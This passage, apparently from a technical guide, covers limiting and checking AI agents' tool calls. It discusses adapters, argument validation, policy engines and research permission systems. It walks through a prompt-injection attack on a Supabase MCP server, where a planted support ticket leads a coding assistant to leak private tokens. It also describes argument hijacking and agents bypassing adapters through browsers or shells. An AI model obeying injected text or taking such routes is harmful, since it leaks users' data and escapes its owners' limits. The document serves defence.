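If a test fails with an error, perhaps because the permissions database doesn't respond, the software leaves the action out. This is the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, but it means that a fault in the database can remove actions the clerk is entitled to use.

In one trial, a user with restricted rights asked the agent to create a client. The system showed the model only three of its six registered actions. Creating clients wasn't one of them, so the agent replied that it didn't have that capability. Early versions calculated the list of available actions once, at the start of a session, and missed later changes to a user's role. The current version recalculates the list when the user's role or workspace changes, and it checks permission again just before an action runs.

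The second test matters because a hidden function may still work if something calls it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common frameworks for building agents and found that they let developers choose which tools to expose but, by default, don't authorise each call. If a developer removes `refund_invoice` from the clerk's list in such a framework, the framework may still not check who is calling it.

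A shorter list also saves money, since the software sends the model a description of every available tool on every turn. Okta's *Fewer tools, fewer tokens* (2026) claims that filtering by identity cut the number of visible tools by more than 90% in some scenarios. Okta sells the filter, and it modelled the figure itself using assumed groups of users rather than customer data.

### The Supabase demonstration

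*Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes an attack that the security company General Analysis staged on an MCP server for Supabase, a database service for software developers. A general tool with a powerful key caused the leak. In the attack, a developer asks Cursor, a coding assistant, to list the latest support tickets. Cursor sends SQL commands to the database through the MCP server, which uses a key called `service_role`. Supabase databases can have row-level security, which are rules about which rows each user may read or change, but this key bypasses them.

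One of the tickets comes from the attacker, who needs no access beyond the ability to file it. The ticket tells the coding assistant to read the table `integration_tokens` and add the contents to the ticket as a new message. If the model follows these instructions, it uses one SQL command to read the private tokens and another to write them into the support conversation, where the attacker can read them like any other reply.

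The developer needed only an adapter such as `list_tickets(count)`, which returns the newest tickets and does nothing else. The attacker's message would still have reached the model, but the model could not have retrieved the tokens or written anything back.

A developer who also wants to answer tickets needs another adapter, `reply_to_ticket(ticket_id, text)`, which brings back part of the risk. The tokens stay out of reach, but the model has just read other customers' tickets, and the attacker's message could get it to paste them into a reply. It is safer to offer the reply adapter only in a task about a single ticket, with no other customer's ticket in the context.

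A read-only connection is a simpler fix, and Supabase's documentation already recommended one when Willison wrote. It stops the agent from writing the tokens back, which Pomerium, a company that sells access gateways, considers the worst step in the attack. Willison agrees that the attacker can then no longer get data out through the database, but he still sees an enormous risk. He uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can send data out. Most attacks of this kind exploit a combination of connectors, so a read-only database doesn't help much if the same agent can send email.

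Tansive, an early-stage tool for controlling what agents may do, instead prevents the same agent from reading both the secret tokens and the attacker's text. In its developer's version of the scenario, an operations engineer's agent may fetch the tokens, but Tansive rejects its queries on tables with user data, so the agent never reads the attacker's ticket. The developer claims that this eliminates the risk of prompt injection for that role, but that is true only if the agent reads no other text from strangers, such as web pages or email.

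Supabase accepted in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that connecting an agent to a live database without further safeguards risks a leak. It also wrote that no customer had reported a leak through MCP and that MCP does not bypass row-level security, although a server may run with higher privileges, as it did in the demonstration. That distinction makes no difference to the developer in the scenario, because row-level security does not restrict the key that Cursor was using.

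Supabase tried wrapping query results in warnings not to follow commands inside them, and it experimented with models that detect dangerous content. Both reduced the risk without eliminating it. The company offers a read-only mode, an option to limit queries to one project, and feature groups that restrict which tools the model can use. It also planned access tokens with separate permissions for tools and data. Supabase now puts its security advice first in the server's setup instructions.

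Its main recommendation is to connect agents to test databases or anonymised copies, never directly to production data. That suits a developer building an application, but an accounts assistant has to work on real invoices, so its owner needs adapters instead.

### Limiting tools to the task

The per-user list still includes refunds when the clerk only wants a summary. Developers can define in advance what regular jobs need, but an assistant that takes any request must have a way to work this out for each task.

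Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, do this with an algorithm, for agents connected to services such as Gmail and Slack. They start from each service's documentation, which lists the operations that every OAuth scope allows. If all the operations under one scope are also available under another, the narrower scope goes below the wider one in a hierarchy. The agent submits a plan of the calls it wants to make, and a solver chooses the scopes for that plan:

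$$\min_{x} \sum_{v} \text{cost}(v)\, x_v \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{v:\ \text{subtree}(v)\,\cap\, S_i \neq \varnothing} x_v \geq 1 \ \text{ for every call } i$$

Here $x_v$ is 1 if the solver selects scope $v$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $S_i$ is the set of scopes that allow call $i$. The subtree of $v$ contains $v$ and everything below it in the hierarchy. Each scope's weight is the number of operations it allows, and the solver minimises the total weight of the selected scopes while covering every call. Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately doesn't always give the lowest total, because services often offer several ways to authorise the same operation. Google Calendar does this for 24 of the 37 operations.

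The user then approves the selected scopes once, for the session or permanently. The agent gets a session token and never receives the user's real credentials. A checker compares each call with the approved scopes before forwarding it with the real credentials attached.

Suppose a user asks for a reply to the latest email and approves read access. The email contains an instruction to delete it after replying, and the model adds the deletion to its plan. MiniScope then has to ask for permission to delete messages, and the protection depends on the user noticing and refusing. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were.

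Zhu and colleagues also asked language models to choose the permissions, using synthetic requests for ten real applications. For tasks involving several applications, GPT-5's choices allowed on average 1.12 times as many operations as the solver's. The choices of Qwen3-30B, a smaller open model, allowed 2.19 times as many. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites another study in which frontier models left out permissions that a task needed and granted sensitive or unused ones, so telling a model to be stricter would not solve the problem. Zhu and colleagues' solver and checker added only 1–6% to the running time.

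The solver also found six configurations with excessive permissions among the ChatGPT and Claude connectors that Zhu and colleagues examined. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes that covered 50 operations, including changing and deleting emails, although it advertised only reading and needed 32.

In these results, "least privilege" means the lowest score on the solver's own measure, which gives reading a label the same weight as deleting a message. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope doesn't address whether the best solution is unique. A task might work with access to either a customer's emails or their contracts, and neither set contains the other. Counting operations will select one, but the company may have good reasons to prefer the other. Zhu and colleagues allow for this by letting developers replace the measure with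 their own.

The scopes also limit how precise MiniScope can be. An approved permission to send Slack messages usually covers everyone in the workspace, so an injected instruction can change the recipient without triggering a new permission request. A company that writes its own adapters can restrict recipients more tightly, for example with a function that replies only to the person who asked the question.

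*SkillScope* (2026) applies the same idea to agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that users add to an agent. It confirmed excessive privileges in 6,590 of 68,312 real skills. Its restrictions reduced skills' actions outside the user's task by 88.56%, while legitimate tasks still worked.

There is less evidence for ordinary office work. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan proposes combining a limit on each role's permissions, a classifier that recognises what the current task needs, and a list of permission combinations that no agent may hold. To make testing possible, he created 600 synthetic workplace requests and labelled each with the permissions it needs from a set of 15.

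The first version of the accompanying company policy produced 46 ceiling violations. Noyan reduced these to 3 by going back and forth between the requests and the policy. Other companies could copy this method, because writing out a few hundred typical requests shows where a policy is too strict before it affects staff. But Noyan states that the result doesn't prove the architecture works, and gives no figure for attacks stopped.

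### Harmless permissions that combine

Suppose the company runs several agents. A mail agent reads letters from customers and adds notes to their records. A refund agent reads those notes and can book refunds, so a customer's letter can influence a refund. A reviewer who looks at each agent separately will miss this, because the mail agent can't move money and the refund agent never opens outside mail.

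Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to find such paths while a company is still designing its agents. Agent $U$ can influence agent $V$ through a shared resource if this set contains at least one pair:

$$M(U, V) = \{(a, b) \in W(U) \times R(V) : \text{node}(a) = \text{node}(b)\}$$

$W(U)$ contains the write actions of $U$, $R(V)$ contains the read actions of $V$, and $\text{node}$ maps an action to its resource. For the mail agent and the refund agent, the shared resource is the customer's notes. Agents can also influence each other through direct messages. Parisel counts these messages in both directions, because the answer to a delegated task can carry injected instructions back to the agent that assigned it.

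Many harmless pairs of agents share a resource, so Parisel adds a score for how widely their combined actions reach across the company. He models the company as a tree with departments as branches and resources as leaves. If the smallest unit that contains two resources is at depth $D$, their distance is $2^{-(2D+1)}$, multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2 for sensitive areas. Before that factor, the distance is 1/8 for two resources in the same department and 1/2 for two in different departments.

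One agent's potential influence on another through a shared resource is the largest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read. If customer notes belong to sales and payment records belong to finance, the mail agent's potential influence on the refund agent is at least 1/2. A company with a threshold of 1/2 would see an arrow from the mail agent to the refund agent. Arrows can also form chains through other agents.

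Approval rights deserve the same attention, because an agent that cannot open payroll may still be able to approve another agent's request for access to it. An ordinary list of permissions may not show this.

Parisel's method identifies connections that could matter, but it does not show that data or instructions flow along them, and he reports no trial against attacks. In the example, the refund agent needs the payment figures but not the notes, so an ordinary change to the adapter can make its read function leave the notes out.

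### Other routes to the same system

Adapters protect the finance system only if the agent has no other way to reach it. Sohail and Haider's list of threats includes direct access from the model to the application's backend, which would bypass every safety layer they built.

Such access can come from tools that seem unrelated to finance. If the clerk is signed in to the finance system in the agent's browser, the agent can change a bank account through the system's web pages, even though no adapter offers that operation. An agent with a shell, which runs commands on a computer, may find the adapter's password in a configuration file and connect directly to the database. With open network access, it can send whatever it has read to any address. Another department's reporting connector may hold a copy of the invoices and accept SQL. An agent may take such a route even when no one is attacking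 it, as Vuppala's test agent did.

The company has to run the adapters separately from the agent, with credentials that the agent's process cannot read. It should configure the agent's machine to connect only to the adapters and the model. It also has to keep a list of every connector on the agent, because a new one can let the agent bypass the limits set by all the others. This setup is realistic for an accounts assistant. A coding agent usually needs a shell and internet access, so adapters alone will protect much less, and the company has to restrict the whole environment in which the agent runs.

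### Missing operations and the pull of the general tool

Writing the adapters is a lot of work. Pan and Hou's system has 85 tools in six areas of business, and a single service can have even more. Scalekit, which sells ready-made connectors, offers 163 tools for Supabase, of which 78 read, 51 write and 34 are destructive. Zhu and colleagues counted 247 operations in Slack. A company needs adapters only for the tasks on its list, but it has to test each one and update it when the business system changes.

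Sohail and Haider, who learned from their own mistake, consider contract design the critical investment. Their contract for updating clients lacked default values for two fields, which caused five validation failures in a row before they corrected it. That error blocked legitimate work, but a forgotten permission test or a weak validation rule would be harder to notice because the agent would keep working.

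Some requests will also fall outside what the adapters cover. If the clerk asks which customers have overpaid more than twice this year, `get_invoice` can answer only by reading thousands of invoices, while `run_sql` would need one command. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* observes that agents are valuable because they are flexible, which tempts developers to give them broad tools and credentials from the start. It recommends measuring wrongly refused requests, the burden on users and delays, as well as blocked attacks. Okta describes pressure inside IT departments to connect everything to everything else, and companies that add connectors faster than they can govern them.

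If complaints lead the company to bring back `run_sql` for reports only, it should give the tool a separate read-only login to a copy of the data that contains just the columns the reports need, and offer it only in tasks where the agent reads no outside text and cannot send email. Even then, one command can return the whole copy. A `list_repeat_overpayments(year)` adapter would answer the clerk's question with less risk, and the company can check a log of requests the agent could not fulfil to see whether enough people ask for it to be worth writing.

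## Rejecting malformed and unauthorised arguments

Even an adapter with only two arguments must handle whatever the model writes in them. The invoice may belong to another company, the amount may be negative, and the call may include a third, undeclared argument. The sketch of `refund_invoice` left most of these problems to one function, `check_refund`, which in a working system becomes a series of checks. Their order matters because later checks rely on earlier ones, and because a refusal at the wrong point can reveal information the clerk is not allowed to know.

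### Seven checks on a refund

Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to work through a list of double payments. The agent's ceiling of 300 euros applies to each invoice on the list. The company is one of several tenants on an online accounting service.

The model's call arrives as text, usually in JSON, a common format for structured data. The software parses this text into named values. If parsing fails because the model stopped halfway through, the software should reject the call instead of guessing the rest. It should also parse the text only once and pass on the result, because parsers handle repeated fields differently. If a call gives the amount twice, a check that reads the first value could approve 80 euros while a finance system that reads the last pays out 300.

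The schema check then compares the values with a declaration like this one, in which amounts are in cents:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "invoice_id": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{4,8}$" },
    "amount": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1 }
  },
  "required": ["invoice_id", "amount"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Checking each call against the tool's declared arguments catches calls that parse correctly but have a missing or impossible value. A refund of minus 300 euros, for example, would lower the invoice's refund total and allow another 300 euros in refunds. The check can also refuse undeclared fields, which JSON Schema, the usual standard for such declarations, accepts by default. An extra bank account field is harmless while the adapter ignores it, but a later version might pass every field to the finance system.

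Business rules catch well-formed calls that aren't acceptable at that moment. For example, the finance department might not allow refunds while it closes the books at the end of the month.

Next, the software looks up the invoice. A well-formed number may belong to no invoice, because the model misread it or made it up. The search covers only the clerk's company, so it cannot find another company's invoice. All later steps use the record from this search.

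Object-level authorization then checks whether this clerk may refund this particular invoice. The clerk's role might allow refunds in general, but the company might let only the head of finance refund invoices issued to its own directors. If the system checked only the tool's name, the clerk's agent could refund those invoices too.

The software should compare the amount with the surplus on the invoice and with the refund limits only after authorization. The surplus rule is also a business rule, but it has to wait because it needs the invoice. If it ran before authorization, the reply "no surplus on this invoice" would tell the clerk about payments they are not allowed to see. A daily limit catches a series of refunds that are each acceptable on their own. In the earlier example, an attacker could trigger 7,500 euros of refunds across 25 overpaid invoices, but a limit of 1,000 euros a day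 would give staff time to notice.

Limits can fail when two calls run at once. Two refunds of 200 euros on the same invoice may both read a previous total of zero and go through, even if together they exceed the limit. The database therefore has to check the total and reserve the new amount in a single step.

The remaining danger is a repeated call after a lost connection. An idempotency key lets the software detect the repeat, but the software should build the key from the task and the arguments, because a model might generate a new key for each attempt. The software should also check for the key before it applies the surplus rule. Otherwise it would refuse the repeat because the first refund had used up the surplus, and the model might report to the clerk that the refund had failed. If the software finds the key, it can return the first booking number. However, two intended refunds of 40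 euros in one task look like a repeat, so the clerk has to book the second by hand.

Here is what happens to six versions of the call. Invoice 2098 belongs to the customer who overpaid by 620 euros, and invoice 7315 exists only at another company.

| Version | Invoice | Amount | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing field | 2071 | None | Schema check |
| Negative amount | 2071 | −80 euros | Schema check |
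| Extra field with a bank account | 2071 | 80 euros | Schema check |
| Another tenant's invoice | 7315 | 80 euros | Lookup |
| Amount over the limit | 2098 | 310 euros | Refund limit |
| Valid call | 2071 | 80 euros | Runs once |

The schema check is fast, needs no database, and rejects three of the five faulty calls. But an attacker who knows the schema can easily avoid those three mistakes, so the later checks matter more for security.

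### A pipeline in a working product

Pan and Hou use six stages in their system for businesses with many shops. The first stage checks the schema, and the second checks a table of which roles may use which tools. The third checks the record against four nested levels: tenant, brand, store and user. For example, a store manager can search for maintenance tickets, but only in their own stores.

The fourth stage adjusts the tool's risk level to the call. The level rises by one if the call affects more than ten records, crosses into another brand, overwrites published content or cannot be undone. It falls by one if the call affects a single record or stays within the manager's own store. If the adjusted level is too high, the fifth stage saves the arguments and suspends the call until a person approves it. The sixth stage runs the tool.

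*Beyond Autonomy*, also by Pan and Hou (2026), describes a related design that handles human confirmation in the risk stage and uses the fifth stage to detect repeats. Every call passes through the six stages, but a second model reviews only the riskier tasks. Pan and Hou report that, on their own platform, this cut the cost of running the models by 58.2% compared with reviewing every task, with similar safety. These figures don't show how many bad calls each stage stopped.

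### Why a well-formed value can still be dangerous

Many model providers can force a model's output to fit a schema by ruling out, at each step, any next piece of text that would break it. This avoids failed calls and may seem to make the server's schema check unnecessary.

The adapter receives only a network request, which doesn't show how the sender produced it. The request may come from an older agent with a different schema, a script or an attacker who has taken over the agent's software. Even when a schema constraint on the agent's output works, it guarantees only the form of the call, so an unauthorised invoice number can fit the pattern as well as an authorised one.

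Text arguments carry a further risk because a valid string can contain a command. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes two flaws in Anthropic's official MCP server for git, a program that tracks versions of source code. The server passed tool arguments into a command line, so anyone who could influence an argument, including through prompt injection, could add their own commands. The server also had a setting that was supposed to confine it to one code folder, but its check on file paths was incomplete, so a call could reach files elsewhere.

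Such flaws are common. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examined 53 vulnerabilities in MCP servers, and in 43 of them outside input reached a sensitive operation. Command injection accounted for 27 cases, flaws involving file paths for 9, and SQL injection for 2.

A strict pattern solves the problem for invoice numbers, which contain only digits. It doesn't work for a customer search, because a name like O'Brien contains an apostrophe, which ends a piece of text in SQL. For that search, the adapter needs to send the command and the name separately, which is the usual remedy for SQL injection. For other programs, *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* recommends calling a library directly or starting the program without a shell.

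File paths need their own check. The path `invoices/../payroll/june.pdf` starts in the invoices folder, but the two dots lead back out of it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, also warns of links inside a permitted folder that point outside it. The program has to work out the final location and then check that location. It is safer still if the model supplies only a document number and the adapter finds the file.

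### Where to write the rules

The simplest place to put the rules is in the adapter's own code, where the refund limit takes one line, next to the data it needs. With dozens of tools, however, the same limit may appear in several places, and an auditor has to read code to find out what an agent may do.

A policy engine keeps the rules in one place. The adapter sends it a description of the user, the operation and the record, and the engine returns a decision. Help Net Security reports that Rittenhouse and Johnson consider default refusal at every tool call the most critical pattern in agent security, and that they name two engines for it, Cedar and Open Policy Agent. In Cedar, the refund rule could look like this:

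```
permit (
  principal in Role::"accounts-clerk",
  action == Action::"refund_invoice",
  resource
)
when {
  resource.tenant == principal.tenant &&
  resource.refunded + context.amount <= 30000
};
```

Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits. But the application has to supply the facts, including the total already refunded. Cedar also doesn't record how much of the limit each refund uses, so the adapter's database has to.

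*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a central server that checks agents' tool calls against rules. Developers add about ten lines of code to each agent, which then sends every call to the server for a decision. The rules can refer to the agent's identity, the arguments, the target address and earlier calls in the session, and administrators can enter them through forms. The server can also ask a language model or a person to judge a call. Luo and colleagues report no measurements, so the system's effect on attacks and ordinary work is unknown. The code that enforces the decisions runs on the agent's side, so the company still has to block other routes to the tools.

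### Progent and changes to the rules

Research languages for agent rules deal with problems that ordinary policy engines leave to the developer, such as permissions that may have to change during a task. *Progent* (2025) uses rules that name a tool and set conditions on its arguments, for example allowing a refund on invoice 2071 of at most 80 euros. A language model writes the rules from the user's task and can update them as work proceeds, while ordinary code checks each call against them.

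Such updates would be dangerous if a line on an invoice could get the model to give the agent more rights. Progent therefore gives each update to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. In effect, it looks for a call $c$ that the new rules allow and the old ones don't:

$$\exists c:\ P_{\text{new}}(c) \wedge \neg P_{\text{old}}(c)$$

According to *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), an update only narrows the agent's permissions if the solver finds no call that the new rules allow and the old rules block. Otherwise the update widens them, and the user has to approve it. The paper cites results in which Progent cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on Agent Security Bench. However, the solver cannot tell whether the first set of rules was right. If the model starts by allowing refunds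 on every invoice, later updates may never correct that.

### Agenra and permissions that run out

Many permissions are good for a limited number of uses, such as one refund or one email. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, built a language for these. The developer writes two lists of permissions, one for the user and one for the application, which correspond to the user's rights and the agent's ceiling. Each permission $k$ has an action $\alpha_k$, a set of resources $R_k$, allowed argument names $K_k$, a condition on the values $\chi_k$ and a number of uses, by default one. For resources known in advance, it matches an action $\alpha$ on resource $r$ with arguments $x$ if

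$$\alpha = \alpha_k \ \wedge\ r \in R_k \ \wedge\ \text{keys}(x) \subseteq K_k \ \wedge\ \chi_k(x)$$

Under the third condition, Agenra rejects arguments that the permission doesn't list. A call needs a matching permission with uses left on both the user's list and the application's list, which keep separate counts. If the user's list allows two emails and the application's allows one, Agenra blocks the second email.

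Each recipient counts as one use, because otherwise the agent could use permission for one email to send a customer's invoice to a hundred people. An address that appears twice counts twice. Agenra reserves a use on both lists for every recipient, and if any reservation fails, it cancels them all and rejects the call.

It deducts the uses before the tool runs and doesn't return them if the tool fails. This prevents a second payment when nobody knows whether the first went through, but a brief network fault can end a legitimate task. Dyad, an open-source app builder that Shivakumar and colleagues examined, restores users' message allowance after a failure, which is reasonable for chat messages but riskier for refunds.

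Widening a limited-use permission can also have the surprising effect of blocking a legitimate task and allowing a forbidden one. Suppose an agent's first permission lets it delete file B once, and its second lets it delete file A once. A developer then widens the first to cover either file. When the agent deletes A, Agenra counts this against the first permission that fits, now the one covering both files. The remaining permission covers only A, so the agent can no longer delete B but could delete A a second time.

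Agenra can check whether changed rules still permit every sequence of calls that the old rules permitted. In a test with 51 changes that Shivakumar and colleagues wrote themselves, it approved all 21 that met this condition and none of the other 30. The check took about a tenth of a second. Passing it doesn't establish that a change is safe. For example, raising a limit from one email to two would pass because all the old sequences are still permitted, but it would also permit a second email.

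Shivakumar and colleagues tested live agents with Agenra, with a guard they wrote by hand in ordinary code, and with no guard. Without a guard, an agent running on a Qwen model sent out a confidential report in 15 of 20 attacked runs. Both guards reduced this to zero. The agent finished its real task in only 5 of 20 runs in each setup, so blocking the leak didn't repair the disruption the attack caused.

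A company with a few adapters has little reason to adopt a new language, since the handwritten guard stopped the same attacks in the trials. It can build the same two counters and reservation step in its own database. Agenra's checks on rule changes are more useful when several teams keep editing a long list of limited permissions.

### Letting a model help with the rules

People can write a reliable rule for refunds because they know what a refund should look like, but they cannot do this for every request that staff might make of a general assistant. Two recent designs use a language model to cover the remaining requests while leaving each final decision to fixed rules.

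In *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a model drafts the rules before deployment from tool descriptions, examples of normal work and records of successful attacks. The SMT solver Z3 then searches for a situation that the draft would allow but a stated safety requirement forbids. If it finds one, the model revises the draft. People review the result, after which the rules stay fixed.

ActGov describes each call the agent proposes with a fixed set of facts. Ordinary code establishes some of them, such as whether an approval is still outstanding. A model supplies others by choosing from a short list, for example whether an argument came from an untrusted source. Rules then allow or refuse the call. Some cover the tools a task needs, some apply to every task, and some require a further step when the target is uncertain.

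Zhang and colleagues compared ActGov with Progent on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks in which outside text sometimes contains legitimate instructions. These are the results with the model DeepSeek-v4-pro:

| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks completed without attack | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDyn: tasks completed without attack | AgentDyn: attack success |
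|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 6.1% | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| Progent | 81.6% | 0.8% | 21.7% | 1.4% |
| ActGov | 75.5% | 0.0% | 60.0% | 0.7% |

Both defences stopped most attacks, but Progent blocked much more legitimate work on AgentDyn. The comparison somewhat favours ActGov, because ActGov's designers ran it and ActGov had learned its rules from other cases in the same benchmarks. When Zhang and colleagues applied the rules learned from AgentDojo to AgentDyn, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 10.0% of its tasks. A company would therefore have to collect examples of its own work and repeat the process when that work changes.

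MetaPermit needs no such examples, because its rules refer to neither particular tools nor particular tasks. For every proposed call, a model answers five questions:

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Does the user want an action? | Yes, no |
| How clear is the request? | Clear, ambiguous, incomprehensible |
| How risky is the action? | High, low |
| How does the tool serve the request? | Directly, as a necessary step, as optional support, not at all |
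| Does the request justify the arguments? | Yes, no |

A fixed list of rules turns these answers into a decision. The rules block a call if the user wanted no action, the request is incomprehensible, or the tool or arguments don't fit. They also block a high-risk call if the request is ambiguous or the tool is optional. Of the remaining calls, they allow those that are low-risk and those that are both clearly requested and necessary for the task, and block the rest. The refund of 4,900 euros to an unknown account should fail on the fifth question.

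With Qwen3-235B, MetaPermit reduced the attack success rate across AgentDojo and AgentDyn from 26.5% to zero, but the share of tasks the agent completed under attack also fell, from 62.4% to 50.1%. The drop was largest for open-ended work, and completion of the shopping tasks fell from 45.1% to 9.3%. Ma and colleagues also gave the model 95 malicious calls along with text that told it which answers would get the calls approved. The model sometimes changed its answer about risk, but MetaPermit refused all 95 calls.

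MetaPermit's rules are fixed, but the model's answers to its five questions can change between runs. When Ma and colleagues repeated 50 decisions 20 times each, only 42% were the same every time, compared with 32% when a model decided directly, without the questions. That is an improvement, but an accounts department would not accept a refund limit that changed from one attempt to the next. In the tests, the same model ran the agent and answered the questions, so a model that had confused Lindner Print with Lindner Paint might repeat its mistake.

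Such a system can still benefit a company if it can only refuse calls and never grant new rights. In the formula for effective permission, the model may help estimate the task's needs $T$, while people set the user's rights $U$ and the agent's ceiling $A$. If the model is wrong, the agent may fail at its task or do something unnecessary, but it cannot exceed the 300-euro limit.

### What a refusal should tell the model

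Most rejected calls are probably mistakes, and the model can correct them if the error message explains what went wrong. For a missing amount, the message should name the field and its format. For the 310-euro refund, it should include the limit and an instruction to refer the case to a supervisor. Ma and colleagues found that agents completed more tasks when refusals included a reason.

An error message can safely reveal the refund limit only if the software adds up all refunds on an invoice, because an agent that knows the limit may try to split a refund into smaller ones. An attacker can also use error messages to refine the next attempt, so the rules have to work even when the attacker knows them. After several refusals, the software should stop the task and alert someone.

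Messages about particular records need more care. If the reply is "access denied" for invoice 7315 and "not found" for invoice 9999, anyone can use the agent to find out which invoices exist. Both calls should produce the same reply:

```json
{
  "error": "invoice_not_found",
  "message": "No invoice with this number is available to you.",
  "next_step": "Check the number with the user."
}
```

The real reason for a rejection belongs in a log that the agent cannot read. Response time can also reveal whether an invoice exists, if the software searches for longer when it does. A lookup that searches only the records the clerk may see largely avoids this, because it treats forbidden and missing invoices the same way.

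Pan and Hou's tools return an error code, possible corrections and a note on whether the agent may retry. One code, `scope_violation`, would help a manager who has picked the wrong store, but returning it for a single invoice number would confirm that the invoice exists. Suggested corrections carry the same risk. If a search for "Lindner" returns possible matches, the software has to remove customers that the clerk may not see.

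Unexpected faults should produce only a general message and a reference number, because the database's error text could pass table names or parts of other records to the model.

### When the policy service is down

A check may also produce no answer, because the policy engine has crashed or the network is slow. The adapter should then fail closed, meaning that it refuses the call. If it let calls through, an attacker could bypass the refund limit by overloading the policy engine.

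When MetaPermit cannot read its model's answers, it treats the request as incomprehensible, the risk as high, and both the tool and the arguments as unsuitable, so its rules refuse the call. Developers also have to make sure that a refusal stops the tool from running. Shivakumar and colleagues warn that the framework around the agent must pass the rejection on, because some frameworks might otherwise catch the error and continue.

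The error message should distinguish "not allowed" from "could not check". An agent that receives "not allowed" should change its plan or ask the clerk, while one that receives "could not check" can try again in a minute. The adapter has to limit these retries, or hundreds of waiting agents will overload the service again as soon as it recovers.

Failing closed makes the policy service a single point of failure for every agent that depends on it. A company can reduce this risk by running a copy of the policy engine next to each adapter. Its rules may become outdated, so the copy should refuse all calls if it has received no update for some time. An accounts department can tolerate even a complete outage, because clerks can still book urgent refunds by hand in the finance system, which enforces each clerk's limits.

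## Catching well-formed calls that aim at the wrong target

Suppose the clerk writes only that Lindner has paid twice and should get 80 euros back. The model picks Lindner Paint and opens one of its invoices, which also shows an overpayment of 80 euros. The call passes all seven checks because the clerk is allowed to refund that invoice, the amount matches the surplus, and the money goes to the account on file. But the clerk meant Lindner Print, which is still waiting for its money, and Lindner Paint had asked to keep its surplus as credit.

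An attacker can also direct a valid call to the wrong target if a tool accepts an account number. The refund adapter takes the account from the customer's file, but the company has no file for a supplier it has never paid, so the model has to copy the account from a document, and injected text can supply a different one. Li and colleagues call this within-tool hijacking, because the attacker uses the tool the user wanted and changes only an argument, such as the recipient. They count 85 such cases among AgentDojo's 629 security tests, including 42 of the 144 banking tests.

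Mix-ups and attacks need different remedies. A mix-up happens when a request fits several records, and the clerk can settle it by choosing one. In an attack, the clerk's request may be clear, so the software has to check where the model got the value.

### When two customers fit the name

*Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) tested agents on 60 office tasks with easily confused targets, such as an email to "Alex" in a company with several people of that name. The agents never chose the wrong tool, but those without a check on the target acted on the wrong person, document or account in 24.0–26.0% of runs. The rate in ordinary work is probably lower, because these tasks were meant to be confusing.

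Their remedy is a gate between the choice of tool and the action. Each tool has a list of targets that the agent must identify first, such as the recipient of an email. For each name $m$ in the request, the software collects the set $\mathcal{C}(m, S)$ of all records in the current system $S$ that could fit. The name is ambiguous if

$$|\mathcal{C}(m, S)| > 1$$

The gate lets the call run only when every required target is a single, identified record. Otherwise the agent has to ask. With this gate, agents never acted on a wrong target, but completed fewer tasks directly because they stopped to ask.

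The gate can work only if the search reveals a second match. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues varied whether the search did so. In one of their 16 kinds of task, a user asks the agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, and there may be two reservations under that name. The table shows how often agents went ahead with an irreversible action. The newest models are Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

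| Matching records | What the search returns | 36 earlier agents | Newest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The record | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two | The first record only | 79% | 93–100% |
| Two | The first record and a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| Two | The first record and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Two | Both records | 20% | 0% |

The newest models always stopped when the search counted or listed the second record. When the search gave no hint of it, they nearly always acted, and a better model would not solve this. Zhao and colleagues prove that if every lookup returns the same results whether there is one record or two, then for any agent

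$$\Pr(\text{acts before asking} \mid \text{two records}) = \Pr(\text{acts before asking} \mid \text{one record})$$

To avoid guessing, the agent has to ask every time, even when there is just one customer. A stricter system prompt has the same limitation. Telling the earlier agents to do only what the user's words authorised cut their rate from 54% to 9% when the search gave a count, but it also made most of them much less willing to act on a single record.

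A better lookup tool avoids this trade-off. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a retail benchmark. When the lookup returned that customer first, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. When the lookup also required a matching street, agents completed tasks about as often as they did with only one customer. This worked for customers who knew their street and gave it truthfully.

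When the accounts assistant searches for "Lindner", the search should return every match the clerk is allowed to see, with details that tell them apart, such as the town and the latest invoice. The refund adapter rejects calls while more than one match remains. The clerk chooses a customer on the screen, and the software stores that customer's number in the session. From then on the adapter accepts only that customer's invoices.

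*Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) proposes a similar rule for customer records. The software accepts a single authorised match, asks the clerk to choose if there are several, and stops if there are none. A single match can still be the wrong customer. If the clerk means Lindner Print but may see only Lindner Paint, a search for "Lindner" returns only Lindner Paint. The model might also search for "Lindner Paint" when the clerk wrote only "Lindner". Searching for the clerk's own words prevents this second error, and showing the customer's full name before the refund gives the clerk a chance to notice either one.

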